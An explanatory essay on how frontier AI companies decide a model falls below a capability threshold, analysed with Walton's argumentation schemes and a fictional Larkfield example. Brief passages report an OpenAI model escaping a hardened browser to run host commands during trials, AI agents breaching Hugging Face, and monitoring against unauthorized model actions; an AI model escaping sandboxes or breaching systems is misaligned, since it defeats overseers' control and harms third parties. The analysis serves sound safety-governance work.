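# Arguing that an AI model falls below a capability threshold and needs only the lighter safeguards

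## Capability thresholds, safeguard tiers and the argument that connects them

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, protect their models according to what the models can do. Each company describes certain dangerous abilities in writing in advance, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Each description is a *capability threshold*, and a model that has the ability needs stronger safeguards than one that lacks it. A *safeguard tier* is the set of security measures and limits on use that applies to models on one side of a threshold. Before releasing a model, the company tests it and makes a *determination*, a formal finding of whether the model has crossed the threshold. This finding usually appears in the *system card*, the safety document that the company publishes with the model.

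The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, contains a typical determination. Anthropic judged that the model has "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of "CB-2", the level at which a model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Mythos and Fable are two names for one model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

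The argument is that the model was found to be below CB-2, so the safeguards that go with CB-1 are enough. If the finding is wrong, the public can buy access to a model that can stand in for a weapons specialist, with safeguards that Anthropic designed for a lesser danger. The evidence for the finding is mostly about what the model failed to do. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, traces most of the determination to red-teaming, exercises in which people try to draw dangerous help out of a model. In these exercises, the model did not supply the strategic judgment or expert-level ideas needed to develop a novel weapon.

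Findings that a model falls below a capability threshold are routine. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research because it is not close to substituting for the company's own scientists and engineers.

### Why companies chose conditional rules

These findings rest on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will protect it with Y. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, with first proposing such policies. Anthropic (2023) published its version that September and limited it to catastrophic risks, which it defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

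People can agree on a conditional rule without agreeing on a forecast. A researcher who expects dangerous models next year and a colleague who expects them in twenty years can sign the same promise, because its requirements apply only once a model reaches the threshold. The rule also lets a company prepare. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wrote its framework as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning how to respond as it came.

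Strong safeguards use computing power, delay releases and turn away some legitimate users, such as a biologist with an innocent question about a pathogen. A company that put its heaviest protections on every model would accept these drawbacks for little benefit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls for risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Under a proportional policy, a company saves money and time when it finds that a model falls below the threshold, which gives outsiders a reason to check the finding.

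### Anthropic: from AI Safety Levels to argued cases

Anthropic's first policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. At first, ASL-3, for example, referred to both a class of models and the protections for that class. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic used the labels only for the protections and listed the capability thresholds separately.

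The same revision changed what a below-threshold finding had to contain. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic relied on tests it had specified in advance, with a numerical safety margin. From version 2.0 onward, it required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", arguing that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. This made the policy more flexible, but readers now had to judge an argument instead of comparing a score with a published pass mark.

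Through 2025 the policy remained strict, and Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The company first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4.

Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, replaced most of this, and four further revisions led to version 3.4, in effect since July 8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and capacity for subterfuge to plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research and development. Each threshold has two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to apply the first set whatever its competitors do. It recommends the second, more ambitious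 set for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to it alone. The company now uses the ASL label only for protections already in use, because it came to find fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

The wording of the novel-weapons threshold, the one that Mythos 5.1 fell short of, is fairly detailed. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon from end to end, where the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnotes fill in the terms:

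- The weapon is one that could cause an event with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs.
- "A small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds.
- "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic adopted this wording on May 26 to make the threshold track the threat more closely. It applied the wording to Mythos 5.1 three months later.

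The consequences of a CB-2 finding, that a model can help with novel weapons, depend on whether one applies Anthropic's own plan or the industry-wide recommendation. For models that can help with known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, access controls for trusted users, continual testing against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and a number of security controls. For models that can help with novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider set of uses, and it will identify the most worrying threat pathways and share policy recommendations with governments. The company's higher tier therefore mainly widens the protections. The industry-wide recommendation is far more demanding, since even well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak or steal the model.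 Anthropic thinks this would probably require security in line with SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale by the research organization RAND.

Anthropic makes this decision internally. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the threats and explains whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, presents the case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. Staff experts draft the reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers. The board and the trust need to approve the decision only when the case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already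 pose.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so helps decide both what the threshold means and whether a model has crossed it. As a check, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and the trust can request an outside review. Outside review is mandatory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, so a report that finds every model below that threshold does not require it.

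### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025, which reduced the capability levels to two, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the associated risks before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, even if it never plans a release.

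The safeguards triggered by a "High" capability level depend on the field, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In biology and chemistry, High requires security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it probably adds safeguards against misaligned behavior when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. For AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls. The commentary also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models.

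On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for an unreleased model, Astra. It had rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. A model reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal.

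By September 1 OpenAI had placed Astra at Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model to get that designation. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen them in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. The resulting safeguards had to cover malicious users and, separately, unauthorized actions by the model itself. OpenAI released the model two days later, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the added protections for internal use: encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all work in which it uses tools, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

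The episode gives a rough idea of the burden of the heavier safeguards, although a second event contributed to OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response to both events, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever is monitored. A company that finds its model below the Critical threshold avoids much of this delay and expense.

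At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends the level and the safeguards. Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework. According to its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working in late September on a framework to codify its newer practices.

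### Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued a third version in September 2025. The framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as levels at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. The framework takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

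Google DeepMind runs "early warning" evaluations, designed to raise an alert before a model reaches a capability level. Because of this margin, a result short of the alert supports a stronger claim than a result just short of the level itself. When a model reaches a level for misuse, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

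| Company | One threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy version 3.4, July 2026) | Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model can stand in for scarce world-leading specialists | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses; policy recommendations on the worst threat pathways | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the trust |
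| OpenAI (framework version 2, April 2025) | Critical cybersecurity: the model builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development as well as before release | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees |
| Google DeepMind (framework version 3, September 2025) | Weapons uplift: the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security for the model and a safety case before general release | An internal governance body |

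In all three systems the company writes the threshold, tests the model against it and rules on the result.

### Why a determination now has legal weight

Since California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, a company that misjudges its own model may break the law as well as its own commitments. The act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

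A published determination looks very much like a statement about catastrophic risk. If California's attorney general challenges one, the case could depend on that exemption. The court would then have to decide whether the company reasoned well from the evidence it had, so a wrong finding might survive if the argument for it was sound. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty on large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 1, 2027.

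Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They therefore commit to finding, for each of these risks, that the model falls below at least one threshold.

Companies address these laws in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with the California act and the EU code, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic likewise handles the statutory definitions outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It tested Mythos 5.1 under both that policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the September finding probably also counts toward legal compliance.

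### Classification under a rule

These determinations use reasoning that is familiar from ordinary life. Suppose someone in France rents a van to move house. An ordinary car license covers vans with a maximum permitted weight of up to 3.5 tonnes, and heavier ones need a truck license. The plate on the van lists a maximum of 3.3 tonnes, so the renter concludes that a car license is enough.

The renter has placed the van in a class and then applied a rule about that class. Argumentation theorists call this an argument from verbal classification. It is a good way to reason, but it can fail. The plate may belong to another vehicle, or the van may have twelve passenger seats, in which case the driver needs a bus license whatever the van weighs.

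Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.1 has the same structure, with two added difficulties. First, evaluators have to infer from tests, rather than read off a plate, whether a model "can functionally substitute" for a scarce expert, and they have to decide what the phrase covers. Second, licensing law specifies what is sufficient below 3.5 tonnes, whereas Anthropic's table gives the protections that each threshold calls for once a model has crossed it. The company therefore has to defend separately the claim that a model past CB-1 but short of CB-2 needs only the CB-1 protections.

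## Writing the argument out in full

Philosophers who study everyday reasoning collect its recurring patterns, which they call argumentation schemes. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, published one for verbal classification in 1996. Walton (2008), in *Arguing from Definition to Verbal Classification*, sets it out in three lines, with *a* for a particular thing and F and G for properties:

- *Individual premise:* *a* has property F.
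- *Classification premise:* anything with property F can be classified as having property G.
- *Conclusion:* *a* has property G.

In the van example, *a* is the van, F is having a maximum weight of no more than 3.5 tonnes, and G is being covered by a car license. This kind of argument is common. *A classification system for argumentation schemes* (Walton and Macagno, 2015) cites a count of arguments from newspapers, court cases and similar sources. Five schemes, including verbal classification, made up 61% of the arguments that annotators had matched to Walton's list.

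Most schemes come with critical questions, which defeat or suspend the argument if the arguer cannot answer them. This scheme has two. Does *a* definitely have property F, or is there room for doubt? Does the general rule hold strongly, or only weakly? Walton applies them to a theologian who tells an opponent, "Your thesis is heresy, therefore it is wrong." To answer the first, the theologian must show that the thesis really is heresy. The second is harder to answer, because "heresy" means only that a view departs from church doctrine, and such a view could still be true.

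### The definition behind the label

Arthur Hastings had covered this ground in more detail in a 1963 doctoral thesis. In one of Hastings's examples, health insurers pay out only about 40 cents of each premium dollar in benefits, so their policies are a poor buy. An unstated standard for what counts as a poor return connects the figure to the label. Hastings proposed seven questions for arguments of this kind:

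1. What definition is the arguer tacitly using?
2. Is that definition acceptable?
3. Does it have exceptions or qualifications?
4. Does an adequate definition need further criteria?
5. Do the facts meet the criteria?
6. Are there enough such facts to justify the label?
7. Would another category fit better?

Four of the seven are about the definition, because changing the definition can change the classification even when the facts stay the same. *Reasoning from Classifications and Definitions* (Walton and Macagno, 2008) gives the example of "full employment". Under one definition, a country has full employment when 5.5% of its people are out of work, while another requires every employable adult to have a full-time job.

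Walton and Macagno therefore put a second scheme underneath the first:

- *Definition premise:* *a* fits definition D.
- *Classification premise:* D is the definition of G, and anything that fits D can be classified as G.
- *Conclusion:* *a* has property G.

They added the words "D is the definition of G" because nothing in the 1996 version connects F to G. Under that version, someone could validly argue that whatever is red is blue, that this thing is red, and that it is therefore blue. Their scheme has three critical questions. Is D an adequate definition of G, given the alternatives? Does the classification rest on a definition that the arguer slanted or merely stipulated? Does *a* fit D?

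In a capability determination, D is the written threshold. The company stipulated it, so the second of these questions always applies. Stipulating a definition is acceptable in itself, but according to Walton and Macagno, a speaker risks a fallacy by presenting a private definition as the one everybody shares. A company takes this risk when it tests a model against its own detailed threshold and then tells the public that the model "lacks dangerous biological capabilities". Most readers will take that phrase in its ordinary sense, which may be much broader than the threshold.

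### Why the conclusion stays provisional

The insurance argument is *defeasible*, meaning that it is reasonable to accept for now but open to defeat by exceptions or new evidence. For example, a 40% return may be poor in one economy and normal in another. By contrast, if all dolphins are mammals and Flipper is a dolphin, then Flipper is a mammal, and no later discovery about Flipper's habits will change that.

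A defeasible argument can still shift the burden of proof. Suppose a company publishes its test results and concludes that its model falls below a threshold. A reader who accepts the premises has a reason to accept the conclusion, and must find a fault in the argument to resist it. The reader might ask whether the testers first removed the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The burden then returns to the company, and the conclusion is suspended until the company answers. If the testers did remove that tendency, the reader again has a reason to accept the conclusion.

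Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes*, treat the critical questions as a list of the ways a scheme can fail. They point out that a critic with no counterargument ready can work through the list looking for weak points. This helps an outsider reading a system card, who seldom has rival test results to offer.

### The negative form

A below-threshold finding uses the scheme in reverse, to keep a model out of a class. Walton illustrates negative classification with a case about the limits of federal power, the U.S. Supreme Court's *US v Morrison* (2000). Congress had given victims of gender-motivated violence a right to sue under federal law, and it relied partly on its constitutional power to regulate commerce between the states. The Court struck the provision down, holding that such crimes "are not, in any sense, economic activity". A logic textbook that Walton cites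 puts the reasoning roughly as follows:

- Everything that Congress may regulate under this power is economic activity.
- No gender-motivated crime of violence is economic activity.
- So Congress may not regulate these crimes under this power.

The argument is valid because, under the first premise, Congress may regulate an activity using this power *only if* the activity is economic, so being economic is a necessary condition. One can dispute either premise, but anyone who accepts both has to accept the conclusion.

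The syllogism also simplifies the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Morrison* describes the classification as the Court's first step in applying a wider test from an earlier case, where the lack of congressional findings about economic effects had also counted. The Court also presumed the law valid at the outset, since it strikes down an act of Congress only on a "plain showing" that Congress has exceeded its powers. If the classification had been doubtful, the law would have survived.

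### The missing premise

A safety policy makes a conditional promise of a different form, that the company will apply heavier safeguards if a model crosses the threshold. When the company finds that its model has not crossed the threshold and concludes that the lighter safeguards suffice, its conclusion, unlike the Court's, does not follow from the premises.

Logicians call the mistake *denying the antecedent*, the antecedent being the "if" part of a conditional. Godden and Walton (2004), in *Denying the Antecedent as a Legitimate Argumentative Strategy*, explain why it fails. The antecedent is a sufficient condition, one thing that would be enough to make the rest true. When it is absent, something else may still make the rest true. Write T for "the model crosses the threshold" and H for "the model needs the heavier safeguards". On the standard reading of "if", the rule is false in only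 one of four possible situations:

| T: the model crosses the threshold | H: the model needs the heavier safeguards | "If T, then H" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True |
| Yes | No | False |
| No | Yes | True |
| No | No | True |

A below-threshold finding rules out the first two rows. The company wants to conclude that the fourth applies, but its rule is also true in the third, where the model has not crossed the threshold but still needs the heavier safeguards.

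The third row is a realistic possibility. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research but none for cyberattacks. It listed cyber operations separately, as an ability that might need stronger safeguards once the company understood it better. A model could therefore have been very capable at cyberattacks and still have fallen below every threshold in the policy.

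A charitable reader can repair the argument by adding a premise. Godden and Walton discuss a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Michael Burke. In the example, someone argues that capital punishment would be justified if it deterred murder, but it does not deter murder, so it is unjustified. Burke assumes the speaker also believes that capital punishment is unjustified if it does *not* deter murder, which would make the argument valid. Godden and Walton object that the speaker never said this, and that the only reason to read it in is to avoid finding a fallacy. Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying antecedents and affirming consequents*, similarly conclude that arguments of this form do not support their conclusions without additional assumptions.

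A safety finding requires the additional assumption that **the lighter tier is adequate for every model below the threshold**. Together with the finding that this model is below the threshold, this assumption implies that the lighter tier is adequate for this model. The company should state and defend the assumption, because it is a substantial claim about the world that readers have no reason to accept without an argument.

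A company might reply that it meant only that its policy does not require the heavier safeguards. That is correct if the policy lists every trigger for them and the model has met none. But a company could fully comply with an inadequate policy, and people affected by the released model also need to know whether its safeguards are good enough.

Denying the antecedent can be legitimate. Suppose a critic says that a model needs heavier safeguards because it has crossed the threshold, and the company shows that the model has not. Godden and Walton consider this a fair move because it removes the critic's reason and returns the burden of proof to the critic. It does not establish that the lighter safeguards are enough, so a company can rely on it only where others have to prove the danger from the start.

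The 2025 Anthropic policy was clearer than most on both points. It allowed the company to deploy a model under the existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The argument needs a sufficient condition like this for the *lighter* tier. The policy also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

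"Sufficiently far away" is also a stricter condition than "below". Anthropic wanted a margin because a customer might fine-tune the model after testing, or a thief might steal and improve it. The size of the margin was a matter of judgment. Under a footnote, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training if a model was "just barely below" the threshold, which suggests that even such a model might have kept the lighter safeguards. The policy still assumed that those safeguards were adequate at that distance from the threshold.

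### One argument laid out

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised a layout for arguments that allow exceptions, and Hastings used it for the insurance example. The *data* are the facts the arguer starts from, and the *warrant* is the general rule that leads from them to the claim. The *backing* is the support for the warrant. The *qualifier* expresses how strongly the claim holds, and the *rebuttal* lists the circumstances in which the claim would not hold.

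Larkfield is a fictional company with a model called Tern. Under Larkfield's policy, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it can take over a well-defended corporate network without human help. In the lighter tier, Larkfield trains the model to refuse to help with attacks and monitors customers' accounts for misuse. The heavier tier adds identity checks and much stronger protection against theft of the model. Larkfield hires professional security testers, who build 20 replica networks and confirm that they can break into each one themselves. Engineers then train away Tern's refusals, give it hacking tools and let it attack each network once. Tern takes over none of them, though it gains a first foothold in six.

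The full argument has two steps, and the claim of the first supplies the data for the second.

| Part | Step 1: Tern is below the threshold | Step 2: the lighter tier is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Tern took over none of the 20 networks | Tern is below the threshold |
| Warrant | A model with the ability would have taken over at least one | The lighter tier is adequate for every model below the threshold |
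| Backing | The networks resemble real ones, and human professionals broke into all 20 | In trials, refusals and monitoring stopped the attacks that weaker models can support |
| Qualifier | Probably | Presumably, until Larkfield upgrades Tern or its tools |
| Rebuttal | Unless better tools or more attempts would bring out more ability | Unless a thief runs Tern without monitoring, or a foothold alone allows serious harm |
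| Claim | Tern is below the threshold | The lighter tier is adequate for Tern |

Writing the argument out exposes two problems, one of them in the first warrant. A model that can take over one such network in ten has a worrying ability, yet it would fail on all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). That is why the qualifier is only "probably".

The six footholds are the other problem. They don't affect the first step, because the threshold covers only takeovers, but they matter a great deal in the second. A human criminal could use Tern for the initial break-in and finish the takeover by hand. If Larkfield published only the score of zero out of 20 and the decision to release, readers could not notice this risk.

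### Six questions for a below-threshold finding

Walton's and Hastings's questions overlap, and neither list covers the missing premise or which side has the burden of proof. The six questions below combine the lists and add those two points.

| Question | What it tests | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the definition clear? | The wording of the threshold | Hastings's first question |
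| 2. Is the definition adequate and unbiased? | The choice of that wording | Hastings's second to fourth; the first two questions of Walton and Macagno |
| 3. Does the evidence show that the model lacks the ability? | The individual premise | Walton's first question; Hastings's fifth and sixth; the third question of Walton and Macagno |
| 4. Which way does doubt count? | The burden of proof | The defeasible character of the argument |
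| 5. Do the criteria track the danger? | The classification premise | Walton's second question; Hastings's seventh |
| 6. Do the lighter safeguards cover what remains? | The missing premise | The gap left by denying the antecedent |

Clarity comes first because evidence cannot settle a question until its terms are clear. Larkfield's testers need to know what "well-defended" means, and whether a single hint from an engineer counts as human help. In Walton's main case, astronomers voted in 2006 for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, then continued to dispute what the definition's terms meant.

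A clear definition can still be slanted. Suppose Larkfield added the words "without human help" to its threshold after learning that Tern succeeds with a hint. The threshold would be precise, but Tern would fall below it only because the company changed it. Walton and Macagno describe a related abuse, in which the definition is fair but the speaker misdescribes the thing being classified, for instance by suppressing relevant evidence. A company would do this if it left its best-performing test runs out of the system card. The third question is meant to detect this kind of misdescription.

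The third question is also harder to answer with a "no" than with a "yes". One clean takeover would prove that Tern has the ability, but a failure proves that Tern lacks it only if the testers gave it a fair chance to succeed.

Testing never removes all doubt, so somebody has to decide in advance which outcome the remaining doubt will favor. Doubt favored the existing law in *Morrison* and the heavier safeguards under Anthropic's 2025 policy. Two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions only because they treat doubt differently. The written argument should therefore state the rule about doubt so that outsiders can see it.

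The fifth and sixth questions are easy to confuse. To answer the fifth, Larkfield has to show that taking over a network *unaided* is the ability that makes a model dangerous, even though a criminal with Tern's help might do as much harm. To answer the sixth, it has to show that refusals and monitoring are enough for whatever Tern can do, including those six footholds. The answers can differ because the safeguards below a well-placed threshold might still be too weak, and strong safeguards can make up for a badly placed threshold.

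The consequences of a bad answer depend on the question. If the definition is too vague or the tests are poor, Larkfield has no sound basis for its finding that Tern is below the threshold. If the criteria miss the danger or the lighter tier is inadequate, the finding stands but no longer supports the release. Critics should say which kind of problem they mean, since a company can answer the second kind by strengthening the safeguards, without running new tests.

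### When is the argument good enough?

The philosopher Christoph Lumer thinks Walton's whole approach lacks a foundation. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (2022), he examines the 104 schemes in the standard collection by Walton and two colleagues, and counts 79 that do not guarantee an acceptable conclusion even when filled in correctly. He complains that Walton requires the premises to be "sufficient" but never explains what sufficiency is, and that Walton moves between burden of proof, cogency and rationality without explaining why a reasonable person should accept the result.

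Lumer considers critical questions useful for finding weak points, but objects to letting the outcome of a dialogue decide whether an argument is good. A clever listener may reject nearly all of a bad argument and a gullible one may accept nearly all of it, but the argument is equally bad either way. Any error a critic finds was already there before the questioning. Lumer would prefer to write the content of the questions into the premises, then add one premise about how reliable such reasoning is (true in about 95% of cases, for example) and another saying that no better information is available, so that the conclusion has a stated probability.

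This is a serious objection for anyone judging a determination. A company could answer all six questions, and a reader would still have no rule for deciding whether the answers were good enough. Lumer's point about dialogue also applies, because few outsiders can inspect a company's tests. Many faults will therefore go unchallenged, and silence from critics is weak evidence that an argument is sound. The company should answer all six questions whether or not anyone raises them.

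Part of the objection has less force here. Lumer acknowledges that the scheme from definition to classification has the form of *modus ponens*, the valid pattern "if P then Q; P; so Q". A below-threshold argument also has that form once the company adds the missing premise. How well the evidence has to support each premise remains an open question.

The best reply to that point is practical. Walton and Sartor (2013) accept that schemes are fallible, but argue that people can correct the mistakes and that schemes help reasoners with limited means move toward true beliefs and good choices. Macagno and colleagues add that someone who keeps collecting evidence loses time and money, so using a scheme is justified if it serves the person's goals better than the alternatives. A company deciding whether to release a model is in this position, because it cannot test forever and has no long record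 of verified determinations from which to derive a figure like Lumer's 95%.

The reply defends using the scheme well, but it gives no rule for when to stop testing. The company has to base that rule on the stakes, and it can set the rule before the tests begin. Anthropic's 2025 standard was that a model be "unlikely" to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques for improving finished models. That is a start, but it puts no number on "unlikely". Larkfield could be more exact by treating Tern as having crossed the threshold unless the tests had at least a 95% chance of catching a model that can take over one network in ten. With one attempt per network, that requires 29 networks, and Larkfield built 20.

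## Testing whether the threshold definition can be applied

Larkfield's calculation assumes that its testers can tell whether Tern has taken over a network. Suppose Tern reads an executive's email for an hour and then loses access. One tester might record a takeover and another a failure. Building nine more networks would not resolve this, because the testers disagree about what the threshold means.

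### Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture

A term is *vague* if it has clear cases but no sharp boundary. "Meaningful uplift" and "significant uplift" are both vague. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task without a model and 80% complete it with one, the uplift is meaningful. If only 11% complete it with the model, the uplift probably isn't meaningful. There is no definite point between 11% and 80% at which the uplift becomes meaningful, and measuring the uplift more precisely would not reveal one.

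A phrase is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct readings. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels". This could mean that the model must be able to exploit flaws across the whole range, from minor to most severe, or that flaws of any severity count. A model that can exploit only minor flaws would fall short of the threshold on the first reading but cross it on the second.

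*Open texture* is harder to spot in advance, because it comes from cases that the drafters never imagined. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who borrowed the term from Friedrich Waismann, illustrated it with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The drafters had decided that quiet in the park mattered more than access for motorists, but they had never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars. The wording therefore doesn't settle the question, and someone has to decide it when the first toy car arrives.

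OpenAI's thresholds may have a similar gap. The Critical threshold describes what "a tool-augmented model" can do, which may not settle whether a model has the ability to break into a hardened system if one copy cannot do it but 300 copies working together can. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI may not have had such teams in mind when it wrote the threshold, but the threshold's purpose suggests that the team's ability should count, since an attacker can run as many copies as the budget allows.

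Before testing starts, a company can fix vague terms in the definition by drawing a boundary and ambiguous ones by choosing one meaning. It cannot anticipate every case, so it also needs someone with the authority to decide unforeseen cases according to the threshold's purpose, and a public record of those decisions.

### How much precision a determination needs

Walton described a standard way to object to a loose term, the argument from vagueness of a verbal classification. In the version that Macagno and colleagues give, it runs roughly as follows:

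- The discussion requires a certain level of precision.
- The argument relies on a term that is too vague for that level.
- So the other side should reject the argument as deficient.

A critic who uses this scheme challenges the argument's language and doesn't need an opinion on whether the model is dangerous. The two sides have to agree on what the terms mean before they can go back to discussing the model.

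Under the scheme, how precise a definition must be depends on the setting. If an executive tells a journalist that a model offers "no meaningful uplift", the journalist will get roughly the right idea. A determination needs more precision, because it decides which safeguards a model gets and a regulator may check it later. It is fair to require that two competent teams with the same evidence would reach the same verdict on the model.

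Almost every ordinary word is vague at the edges, so without a limit like this the objection would rule out almost any threshold defined in ordinary words. "Meaningful uplift" is precise enough to apply to a model that gives novices no help at all, but it is too vague when competent people would disagree about whether the measured uplift is meaningful.

### What testers can measure in the current thresholds

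The table takes the biological and cyber thresholds phrase by phrase, using OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Threshold | Phrase | What a tester could measure | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Participants' education and laboratory experience | Which background counts as basic |
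| | Compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Results of a group that has only those tools | How to recreate the internet of 2021 |
| | "Meaningful" assistance | The difference in success rates | How large a difference is meaningful |
| | Enables them to create known threats | Success on harmless stand-in tasks | Whether the tasks add up to making a weapon |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Very little, since a direct test would be dangerous | Whether a design is new, workable and deadly enough |
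| | The full engineering or synthesis cycle "without human intervention" | How often a person steps in during a harmless automated run | Whether the harmless run is as hard as the real one |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | "Reasonably hardened" targets | Which defenses the target has | Which defenses are reasonable |
| | Operations "end-to-end" | Whether the model gets from the first scan to the goal | Where an operation begins and ends |
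| | "Operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | How many flaws the model exploits | Which flaws matter to real attackers |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | "Functional zero-day exploits" | Whether the exploit works and the software's makers knew of the flaw | Little |
| | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | The number and type of systems | How many is many, and which systems are critical |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Budget and staff | Where "medium" ends |
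| | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | At most, part of the calculation | How many people will try, and how much harm each success does |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks for additional expected harm on a severe scale | Gains in speed or success on test attacks | Which attacks are high-impact, plus the same forecast of harm |

Even phrases in a threshold definition that look measurable can be awkward to test. A tester who wants to compare a model with the tools of 2021 cannot simply give the control group a search engine, because today's search engines have AI built in.

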